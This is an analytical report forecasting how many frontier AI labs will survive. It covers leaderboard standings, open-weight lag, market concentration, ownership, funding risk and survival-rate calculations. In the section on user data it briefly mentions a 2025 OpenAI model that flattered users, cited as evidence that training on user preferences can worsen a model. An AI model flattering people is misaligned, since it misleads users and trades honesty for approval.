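| Cut-off | Date in 2026 | Labs known to pass | Count |
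|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the best model overall | November 17 | Anthropic | 1 |
| Makes one of the four best models | October 27 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Makes one of the four best models | November 17 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Less than four months behind | December 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot | at least 4 |
| Leads at least one of nine tests | October 27 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Moonshot | 5 |
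| Less than six months behind | December 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, Amazon | at least 5 |

Microsoft appears nowhere in the table. It trains its own models, but its connection to the frontier is mainly through its stake in OpenAI.

Some regulators identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. A single lab may make several of these models. If each lab had trained three, 30 models would mean ten labs.

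A fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass as computing gets cheaper, so the count can rise even if the same companies remain at the frontier. Epoch AI also considered a moving threshold, counting models trained with more than a tenth of the computing used for the largest model. Historically, about three models passed it in a typical year. Epoch AI's median projection was that the number would grow 11 percent a year and reach 11 in 2030, which implies about seven in 2026.

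### From one leader to several

The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) described a market with one clear leader. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and OpenAI had most of the sales. By November 2024, when they published a revised version, 16 labs had models that outscored the original GPT-4.

This was a much smaller change at the frontier than it sounds, because the original GPT-4 was by then 20 months old. The scores came from a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. If one model's score is higher than another's by Δ points, its chance of winning a comparison is

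P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model had 1,340 points and the original GPT-4 had 1,186. That 154-point difference gives the newer model a 71 percent chance of winning a comparison, so a lab that had only just passed the original GPT-4 would have lost about seven in ten against the leader.

Google, xAI and Anthropic were much closer to OpenAI, with 1,303, 1,290 and 1,286 points. Anthropic's model would be expected to win 42 percent of its comparisons with OpenAI's, and Meta's, at 1,267 points, 40 percent. If frontier labs are those with models close to the best of the day, their number had risen from one to four or five, and it was about the same two years later.

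Labs moved in and out of the leading group during those two years. xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete. xAI then fell behind, but by August 2026, as part of SpaceX, it was back alongside OpenAI. Grok 4.6 had improved on its predecessor's score by five points in just over a month. By late October no SpaceX model was among the top six, although Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since August.

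The three leading labs in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google and xAI. Two years later they were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One of the three had dropped out, a yearly rate of

1 − (2/3)^(1/2) = 0.184

or 18 percent, which is within the range for phone makers. But xAI was only four points ahead of Anthropic in 2024, so it had barely better than an even chance of winning a comparison between them. If Anthropic had been third instead, the rate would have been zero. Two years of data on three companies cannot replace a historical base rate.

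### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones affects how many companies can stay in business at the frontier. A lab will struggle to charge high prices for a model that is no better than one its customers can download.

Raschka measured the gap by counting back from the day a model's parameters became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on November 4. The lag had grown to 93 days by December 3, because it increases by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Lags at launch for other major releases ranged from 71 days, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, to 175 days, for Amazon's Ergo on December 1, 2026.

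Other broad measures give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Open models lag further behind on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and estimated a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. One likely reason is that published questions can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intends it.

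Artificial Analysis's own figures suggest the same thing. When it revised its index in October, it based 60 percent of the score on private questions or answers, and the gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 3 points to 12. The company also added harder scientific and programming tasks, which may explain part of the increase. On a test of scientific research work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent and the leader 63. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters, and the best models that people could download scored 32 on the index, 26 points behind the leader.

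Estimates for the same model can differ widely. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it launched in July 2024. Using a composite of four tests, SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models took until that release to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had launched more than a year earlier. Three months is therefore best read as a low estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, especially for difficult work unlike the published tests. The closed labs may also have better unreleased models.

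### Concentration in models, cloud computing and chips

Akimitsu calculated HHIs for the whole chain of industries that AI depends on, from the models back to the machines that print chips.

| Market | What the shares measure | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Models released in 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Model use | Use through OpenRouter, July 20, 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
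| Cloud computing | Revenue in 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Supply in 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Supply in 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | Supply of machines | 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu concludes that models are the least concentrated part of the chain and that public debate about competition has focused on the wrong part. The figures for packaging and lithography are hard to dispute, but the two figures for models are much weaker. TSMC does about 90 percent of the packaging that joins processors to memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced lithography machines.

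The developer index comes from 164 models that Epoch AI's database classed as frontier models in 2025. Its score is what 20 developers with equal shares would produce. That is far more than any of the counts of leading labs above, so many of the models must have been well below the frontier. The index also gives every model the same weight, so a lab that released eight minor models would have twice the share of one that released the four best models in the world.

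The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, which lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. About a dozen providers shared most of the use, and the largest had 19 percent. No company would count as a frontier lab if the definition required a 20 percent market share.

Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. But people who choose OpenRouter probably want to switch between models, and the data leaves out banks that buy directly from Anthropic and people who use the ChatGPT app. Korinek and Vipra found in 2024 that OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue after its technical lead had shrunk.

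A different sample could easily change the conclusion. A market is highly concentrated by the US standard if one company has more than 42.4 percent of it, however small the others are, because 42.4 squared is about 1,800, which is the threshold. If OpenAI or another lab has that much of all AI use, the whole market is highly concentrated even though the part that goes through OpenRouter is not. Akimitsu acknowledges that OpenRouter is only a proxy. The index is also a lower bound, because it leaves out the squared shares of small providers that OpenRouter groups together.

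Shares of revenue could also differ from shares of use. In August, Anthropic charged $25 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of output from Claude Opus 5, and SpaceX charged $6 for the same amount from Grok 4.6. If two companies sold equal amounts at those prices, the more expensive one would have 81 percent of the revenue. Their HHI would be 5,000 by use and about 6,900 by revenue.

Akimitsu's most useful finding about models may be how concentration by country differs from concentration by company. Of the 164 models, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. Concentration by country, measured by the HHI, rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to about 5,540 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models from part of the year. A forecast that ten labs will survive could be correct and still miss that one government has power over most of them.

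### Who owns the labs and supplies their computers

Most labs near the frontier belong to large listed companies or depend on them for computing power. The table includes dates for entries whose ownership or suppliers may have changed.

| Lab | Owner or main shareholders | Listed on a stock exchange? | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No parent; Amazon and Google are large investors | Yes, since November 2026 | Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds; Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips |
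| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation with about 26% and Microsoft with about 27% (October 2025) | No | Several clouds, including Microsoft's and Oracle's; mainly Nvidia chips |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose two founders hold most of the votes | Parent is | Its own data centres and chips |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Yes | Mostly its own data centres; mainly Nvidia chips |
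| SpaceX's AI division | Elon Musk holds about 84% of SpaceX's votes | Parent is, since June 2026 | Its own data centres; Nvidia chips |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder | Yes | Its own cloud; mainly Nvidia chips |
| Amazon | No controlling shareholder | Yes | Its own cloud and chips, and Nvidia chips |
| Alibaba, maker of Qwen | No parent | Yes | Its own cloud; Nvidia and Chinese chips |
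| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his hedge fund (2025) | No (2025) | Nvidia chips (2025) |
| Moonshot | Outside investors, including Alibaba | No (2025) | Nvidia chips (2025) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | Founders and outside investors | Yes, since January 2026 | Nvidia and Huawei chips |

Musk holds 84 percent of the votes in SpaceX (Parekh 2026, *‘The Fix Is In’ in AI*), so he can decide what its lab does even though anyone can buy shares in the company. Zuckerberg and Alphabet's founders have similar power. Control of Anthropic and OpenAI is more complicated, because a trust helps choose Anthropic's directors and a foundation helps choose OpenAI's.

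SpaceX's position could change again if it merges with Tesla. Musk said in October that the two companies had set up committees to discuss a merger, which holders of a majority of all Tesla shares would have to approve. Musk has only about 20 percent of the votes at Tesla, so the terms of the merger would determine how much control he kept over the combined company and its lab.

Labs listed on the stock market are easier to study because they have to publish accounts. SpaceX's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion, and $7.6 billion of it came from its AI business, nine times as much as a year earlier. But an AI division's revenue is a poor guide to the success of its models. The Information's report on the results, which Parekh cites, credited a fast-growing cloud business, so some of the AI revenue probably came from renting out computers.

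Several of these companies are competitors, suppliers and investors at once. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, rent computers to it and sell access to its models, while also developing competing models. OpenAI made its models available on Google's cloud in October 2026, which put them on all three big American clouds, where Anthropic's models already were. A lab with three cloud partners is safer than one that depends on a single company, but those three cloud providers together had 63 percent of the world market in 2025.

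The labs also share risks through their processor supply. Akimitsu reports that Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI processors. Google designs its own, but TSMC makes both companies' processors, so an interruption at TSMC would affect almost every lab in the table at once.

### Labs that have arrived and left since 2022

Many of the labs that joined the leaders after ChatGPT's release were founded in 2023. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started that year, as did Mistral in France. Well-funded labs have started since, including Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines in 2025, but none founded after 2023 is among the leaders in the rankings above. This resembles tyres and television, where early entrants were much more likely to become leaders, although the newest AI labs have had little time to catch up.

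Few of the labs that left went bankrupt.

| Lab | Type of exit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MosaicML | Sale | Databricks, a data software company, bought it in 2023 |
| Google Brain and DeepMind | Internal merger | Alphabet combined its two labs in 2023 |
| Adept | Hire-and-license deal | Amazon hired its founders and some of its staff in June 2024 |
| Character.AI | Hire-and-license deal | Google hired its founders and some of its researchers in August 2024 |
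| 01.AI | Withdrawal | It stopped training very large models in early 2025 |
| Baichuan | Withdrawal | It gave up competing in general-purpose models in 2025 to concentrate on medicine |

Adept had been building models that could operate other software. When it announced its deal with Amazon, it said that continuing to train its own models would have taken a lot of fundraising effort. Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection a few months earlier. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, kept its app and said it would make more use of other companies' models. Adept and Character.AI both survived, but neither was still trying to build the best general-purpose models.

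The Chinese withdrawals show how quickly a lab can leave the competition. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra named 01.AI among the labs ranking very close to the top four. Within about three months, 01.AI had given up training the largest models. It then used other companies' models, including DeepSeek's, to build products for businesses.

Korinek and Vipra's account gives a small group to follow. They named eight labs at or near the top: OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, 01.AI, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen. Two years later, seven were still training their own general-purpose models. The yearly exit rate was

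1 − (7/8)^(1/2) = 0.065

or 6.5 percent. If xAI's merger into SpaceX also counts as an exit, six remained and the rate was 13.4 percent. Musk controlled xAI both before and after that merger, so the lower figure is the better one for a forecast of who will be in control.

Both rates probably understate the risk in this period, because the list was made after the deals with Inflection, Adept and Character.AI and so excludes them. Adding those three companies and starting the count in early 2024 would raise the rate but would also bias the sample towards famous failures.

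### Ordinary AI companies are a poor guide

Official records include thousands of AI companies and are one possible source of survival rates. *Code, Capital, and Clusters* (Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath, 2026) covers 4,392 British companies and universities that develop AI products or services. The number that dissolved each year rose from 27 in 2020 to 101 in 2024, or from 0.85 to 2.29 percent of all those ever registered.

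An exit rate should leave out companies that have already gone. By the end of 2024, 478 had dissolved and 3,914 remained. Since 219 had joined during the year and 101 had left, about 3,796 were operating at the start of it, and the exit rate was

101 / 3,796 = 0.027

If 2.7 percent of companies dissolved each year, 87 percent would survive for five years, compared with 48 percent of the dot-coms in the venture capital fund's files. Some of the difference is probably because Ashraf and colleagues started from a recent directory of AI organisations, which would tend to omit those that had failed long before. Their data contain 181 organisations registered from 2000 to 2005 but no dissolutions in those years, which include the dot-com crash.

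The rise in dissolutions is more informative than their number. Technology companies that dissolved had typically lasted four years, and many companies founded in the busy years around 2020 were reaching that age by 2024. Ashraf and colleagues projected a dissolution ratio of 2.2 percent for 2030, but the projection is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from below zero to 4.6 percent.

Most of these businesses also face different risks from a frontier lab, which can fail if investors refuse to pay for another round of training. Large companies make up 5 percent of Britain's AI firms and earn 85 percent of the revenue. A small firm that analyses medical scans or predicts customer demand can use another company's model, so it doesn't need to raise billions of dollars for the next one, but it can fail if it loses a few customers.

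In the British data, a company also counts as active unless it is insolvent, in liquidation or off the register. DeepMind was an independent British lab until Google bought it in 2014. It would still count as a survivor under this definition, although another company has controlled it for more than a decade.

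## Adjusting the historical rates for the economics of AI

In past technology booms, leading companies lost their places at rates from about 5 percent a year among the largest web companies to 21 percent among phone makers. AI differs from those industries in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Training costs are rising quickly, but competitors copy results within months. Many labs depend on investors, while others belong to some of the world's richest companies.

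### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly when one company can supply all the customers more cheaply than two could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They mainly respond to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, but treat Vipra and Korinek's paper as an example of the same reasoning.

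Vipra and Korinek's case starts with the cost of training. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and a newcomer would have to recover a similar sum from far fewer users. Goldstein and Salib reply that this cost should be judged against the size of the market. They put GPT-5's training at perhaps $1 billion, the yearly cost of running ChatGPT at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On those figures, one company would spend $6 billion to train a model and serve ChatGPT's users. Two companies that each trained a model and split the users would spend $7 billion, or 17 percent more, and the revenue would easily cover it.

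The condition for a natural monopoly therefore holds in this example, but only weakly. If training cost $10 billion and running costs stayed the same, a second company would add 67 percent to the total cost. The $1 billion figure may be too low. Vipra and Korinek point out that such estimates usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

The argument also relies on trained models being cheap to use. If each extra answer costs little, the average cost keeps falling as a lab gains users, and the largest lab can undercut the others. Goldstein and Salib answer that airlines and power plants also combine high fixed costs with low running costs, yet support several competitors. But some evidence suggests that size helps AI companies. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices, found that a model's price rises with its training cost to the power of 0.432,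 so a model that costs twice as much to train would sell for only 35 percent more. Labs can spread the rest of the added training cost over more users, which is difficult for a lab that has few.

The two sides nearly agree about user data. Conversations with users can improve a model, which may attract more users, but Vipra and Korinek themselves called such effects "relatively minor". Goldstein and Salib think they now matter even less, because labs increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Good practice problems are therefore more valuable than a large number of users. Goldstein and Salib also cite OpenAI's trouble in 2025 with a model that flattered people as a sign that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse. They accept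 that data from real work could become important for jobs that a computer can't easily simulate, such as an electrician's.

Users' habits could still protect a leader. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, Korinek's summary of his later paper with Vipra, warns that people who are used to one AI system may not want to learn another. So far, such habits have given OpenAI little protection. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 percent in the three years to early 2026, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months.

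Goldstein and Salib set vertical integration aside to keep their analysis clear, which leaves that part of the argument largely unanswered. A company integrates vertically when it combines with its suppliers or with businesses that use its product. Google, for example, trains its models on its own chips and builds those models into Gmail. A competitor might have to enter several markets at once to match Google's costs. Goldstein and Salib add that the effects of integration are hard to predict, since Google's chips also gave Nvidia a new competitor. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, could use that position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI has since reduced this danger by using several clouds, but independent labs still buy computing power from competitors.

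Much of the disagreement comes from how each side defines the market. Vipra and Korinek predicted a few companies at the frontier and intense competition behind it. Goldstein and Salib count models six months behind the frontier as competitors, so they see a crowded market. Both descriptions fit late 2026. The narrower market is the relevant one for forecasting who controls the most capable models. Companies behind the frontier can keep prices down without joining it, and they may reduce the number of frontier labs by taking some of those labs' income.

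### Imitation against rising budgets

Followers benefit from falling costs. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. After *t* months it would be

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/8)

The formula only partly supports their conclusion that matching the best model is cheap six months later. It gives 59 percent of the original cost after six months and 35 percent after a year. After 21 months, roughly the time between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3, it gives 16 percent, or about $16 million. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on V3, which was a better model than GPT-4, but that figure excludes the research that led up to V3.

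Goldstein and Salib's other reason is that a model's ability rises slowly with the computing power used to train it. If ability were proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.1, doubling ability would take 1,024 times as much computing power, and a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach 79 percent of the leader's ability. But small differences in ability can matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task without error 37 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time. Customers with long, difficult tasks may therefore keep paying for the best model.

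Followers can also copy more directly through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Vipra and Korinek cited research from 2023 in which such copies did well on general questions but lacked the original's range. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) expects distillation to work better now that labs can start from a good open-weight model. In its scenarios, the cost of matching an earlier frontier model falls towards $5 million by 2030, while a new frontier model costs $18 billion to $38 billion. The leading labs would then be like luxury carmakers, selling their most expensive models to a minority of customers. These projections depend on assumptions about the price of computer memory.

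Imitation shortens the time a leader has to recover its costs. If a lab spends $6 billion on a model, it has to earn $1 billion a month above its running costs to recover that if competitors match the model after six months, or $2 billion a month if they match it after three. Goldstein and Salib think this works well because temporary profits reward the leader and the prospect of losing them makes it keep improving. They don't show that the profits would be large enough to pay for the next model.

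Rising training budgets reduce the number of labs that can stay at the frontier. Korinek and Vipra observe that a market of a given size supports fewer labs as the investment each one needs goes up. A simple version is

n = sR / F

where R is the industry's yearly revenue, *s* is the share of it that labs can spend on developing models, F is the yearly cost of staying at the frontier, and *n* is the number of labs that can afford it. If revenue is $100 billion, labs can spend 30 percent of it and the frontier costs $6 billion a year, the market supports five labs. If the cost triples while revenue doubles, it supports three. If both triple, it still supports five.

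It is unclear whether revenue or cost will grow faster, as Korinek and Vipra acknowledge. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models roughly tripled each year for 15 years. In the memory-scarcity scenarios, the cost of a frontier model about doubles each year. Revenue has recently kept up. Anthropic's quarterly revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost triple the figure a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

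But Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. A company needs to grow 19 percent a quarter to double its revenue in a year, and about 32 percent to triple it. Anthropic is still above both rates, but would fall below them if its growth slowed by the same proportion again, to about 15 percent.

### Lab finances and the risk of a funding bust

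Anthropic came close to covering its costs in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 percent of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. OpenAI had a larger adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion and spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

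Anthropic's greater risk comes from the future payments it has committed to make. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the $895.4 billion covers purchases and leases but excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the main commitments equal 13 years of revenue. If annual revenue doubled in each of the next three years, they would equal less than two years of revenue at the new level. A lab with such commitments can get into trouble if its sales grow more slowly than it planned.

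In a funding bust, investors stop paying for expected growth. A lab that spends more than it earns then has to cut its training budget, find a buyer or close. Many labs would face this choice at once, so few could afford to buy the others, and cash-rich companies could buy them cheaply. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

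American railroads had three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026), and at the peak in the early 1870s construction took up nearly 5 percent of GDP. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that the industry consolidated after a financial panic in 1873, and that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. J. P. Morgan's group, for example, combined bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway. The consolidation took about 30 years, so it is weak evidence about the next five years. Telecommunications consolidated faster. Several carriers went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and by the mid-2000s a handful of large companies controlled most of the broadband network.

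A bust in AI might also leave less for newcomers to use. Railway track lasted for decades, but Kshirsagar gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years. A new company could not compete at the frontier with a bankrupt lab's old chips, though it could keep using and improving the lab's open-weight models. Kshirsagar expects that only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta could survive, because their other businesses bring in enough cash to keep buying new chips. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* likewise argues that these companies' wealth lets them bear losses while they look for profitable uses of AI.

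Even these companies are taking large risks. According to Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and their forecast for 2026 was $755 billion. That would be 2.4 percent of American GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the telecommunications boom. They conclude that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. In testimony to the Senate banking committee, West (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley projection that large technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash.

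Wachter and Wachter use this spending to infer how much the companies expect from AI. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the investments to break even. This calculation is not evidence that the spending is justified, because the companies may be copying one another, as venture capitalists did in the model of the dot-com cascade. Wachter and Wachter also assume that companies can always raise the money they need, so their model can't estimate the chance of a funding bust.

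The rich companies and the independent labs could get into financial trouble at the same time. Wachter and Wachter expect Amazon to spend $285 billion in 2027, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to using huge numbers of its chips. If Anthropic could not pay, Amazon would lose a major customer just when it needed the income. Amazon might then buy Anthropic or take control of it to protect its investment. Rich owners and suppliers therefore reduce the risk of a lab closing more than they reduce the risk of it changing hands.

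A bust makes many labs exit at the same time, which a small increase in every lab's yearly exit rate would not capture. If there were a 10 percent chance each year of a bust that removes half of the independent labs, their average exit rate would rise by 5 percentage points, but all of the additional exits would happen in bust years.

### If AI speeds up AI research

None of the earlier industries had a product that could do as much of the work of designing its successor as AI can. A lab with a better model writes and tests code faster, so it finishes its next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. In 2024 they cited Google's announcement that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

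Whether this would lock in a leader depends on how quickly findings spread. Suppose the leader is G months ahead. For every month of its lead, better tools gain it an extra *a* months of progress each month. Its competitors recover a share *c* of the gap each month by imitation. The lead then changes at the rate

dG/dt = (a − c)G

so it grows if *a* is larger than *c* and shrinks if it is smaller. If a three-month lead makes the leader 10 percent faster, *a* is about 0.033. Without imitation, the lead grows to 6.7 months after two years. If competitors also recover 5 percent of the gap each month, it shrinks to two months.

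A lab could make its lead last by keeping its best model for internal use, so that competitors couldn't use the model or train on its answers. Keeping its methods secret would have a similar effect, and Korinek and Vipra note that labs published their research more freely before ChatGPT. But researchers change jobs, and a competitor's AI may make the same discovery a few months later. Further progress may also become harder, or a shortage of chips for experiments may limit how much faster the leader can go.

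In the extreme case, a model could improve itself without human help, and Korinek and Vipra think the first lab to build one might become a large monopoly. If that happened, exit rates from the tyre and DRAM industries would not help predict how many AI labs survive.

There is little sign of lock-in so far, since Google went from well behind the leaders to third place within three weeks in autumn 2026. But that ranking covers only publicly available models, so it would not show a growing gap between the labs' internal ones.

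### Would a new approach favour newcomers?

Today's leading labs all build large language models, and their experience might lose much of its value if a different approach turned out to be better. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that the existing labs would quickly adopt the new approach. The essay is about how soon human-level AI might arrive, but the argument also applies to competition. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because labs had to scale up. They now have the computers, so any frontier lab willing to bet on a new approach could soon train very large models with it. If current methods stopped improving, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while labs tried ideas they already had.

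Alexander estimates the timing with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a while will probably last about as long again. If the current approach is *a* years old, the chance that an equally important one will appear within *t* years is

P(t) = t / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. Alexander calculates from this a 25 percent chance that it will be replaced within three years. The same method gives 36 percent within five years and 53 percent within ten. These estimates are rough because they use only the transformer's age.

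The historical evidence partly contradicts Alexander's view of the incumbents. The vacuum-tube makers got most of the government's semiconductor research money and still lost their lead. Goldstein and Salib give a closer example. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer and had plenty of money and computers, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Alexander also writes that labs won't risk new approaches while the current one keeps working, which would give a newcomer time to develop an alternative.

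A newcomer today would need much more money than OpenAI did in 2018, when it released its first GPT model. If the newcomer's idea worked, a frontier lab could copy it or hire the people behind it. New approaches might therefore change the leader among existing labs more often than they add a new lab to the frontier.

### What governments can do

Governments can change the number of frontier labs through rules, subsidies and their own purchases. One possible rule is release vetting, which requires a government to approve a model before its developer releases it. Vipra and Korinek point out that the cost of complying with regulation is largely fixed, so large companies can afford it more easily. If vetting a model cost $50 million, that would be 0.25 percent of yearly revenue for a lab with revenue of $20 billion, and half for a lab with $100 million. Vetting also takes time. If it delayed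 an American lab's release by two months, and a foreign competitor three months behind faced no delay, the American lab's lead in the market would shrink to one month.

American export controls on chips make it harder for Chinese labs to get the best hardware, which should raise their exit rate. But Korinek and Vipra report that China responded with heavy state investment, including a $47.5 billion chip fund. Moonshot was still close to the frontier in late 2026, so the controls had not removed Chinese labs from the competition, though Moonshot might have been even closer without them. State support can also keep a lab going after private investors would have given up, as it did for a time with Elpida.

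A government can also penalise a single company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. Anthropic's revenue kept growing and it listed on the stock market in November, so the designation did not threaten its survival. A lab that relied on government contracts might have had to give in, sell or close.

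### The adjustments together

The table gives the likely effect of each difference on labs at or near the frontier, compared with the past industries.

| Difference | Exit | Entry | Concentration | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising training budgets | Higher | Lower | Higher | Strong on costs; moderate on exits, because revenue has grown too |
| Fixed costs spread over many users | Higher for small labs | Lower | Higher | Moderate |
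| User data | Little effect | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Moderate; both sides consider the effect small |
| Vertical integration | Lower for divisions, higher for independent labs | Lower | Higher | Moderate |
| Fast imitation and open-weight models | Higher, because leaders have less time to recover costs | Higher just behind the frontier | Lower across all models, unclear at the frontier | Strong that followers stay close; weak on exits |
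| Easy switching between models | Higher for labs that fall behind | Higher | Lower | Moderate |
| Funding bust | Much higher, with many exits at once | Lower | Higher | Moderate on the effect; weak on timing |
| Rich owners and suppliers | Fewer closures, more changes of control | Lower for independent labs | Higher | Moderate |
| AI that speeds up research | Higher for followers if findings stay secret | Lower | Higher | Weak |
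| New technical approach | Higher for labs that miss it | Slightly higher | Unclear | Weak |
| Release vetting | Higher for small labs | Lower | Higher | Weak |
| Export controls and subsidies | Higher for labs cut off from chips, lower for subsidised ones | Mixed | Higher within each country's market | Moderate |
| Penalties against one lab | Higher for that lab | Little effect | Slightly higher | Weak; one case, and the lab survived |

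## Calculating a forecast of how many frontier companies remain

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon were the five labs known to be less than six months behind the best public model in early December 2026. How many of them will last depends first on the yearly exit rate, h. The history of DRAM suggests a rate of at least 4.5 percent, and the dot-com start-ups suggest 13.7 percent. The survival formula, S(t) = (1 − h)^t, where S(t) is the chance that a lab lasts t years, gives these results.

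| Years from now | Expected survivors at 4.5% | Expected survivors at 13.7% | Chance all five survive at 4.5% | Chance all five survive at 13.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 79% | 48% |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 32% | 3% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 10% | under 0.1% |

At the lower rate of 4.5 percent a year, for example, each lab has a chance of 0.955³ = 0.871 of lasting three years. Multiplying by five gives 4.4 expected survivors, and raising 0.871 to the fifth power gives the 50 percent chance that all five last.

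The dot-com rate counts an acquired start-up as a survivor. If a sale counts as an exit, as it should in a forecast of control, the exit rate rises to 16.5 percent, leaving 2.9 labs after three years and 0.8 after ten. But it would be wrong to count a merger like xAI's with SpaceX as an exit, because Musk remained in control. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) reported that the merger also gave xAI access to SpaceX's capital.

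### Why several labs may fail together

These calculations treat each lab's survival as a separate coin toss, although the labs share investors, suppliers and customers. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a funding bust within three years. In a bust each lab exits with probability 0.5, and otherwise with probability 0.05. The chance that all five survive is

0.3 × 0.5⁵ + 0.7 × 0.95⁵ = 0.009 + 0.542 = 0.55

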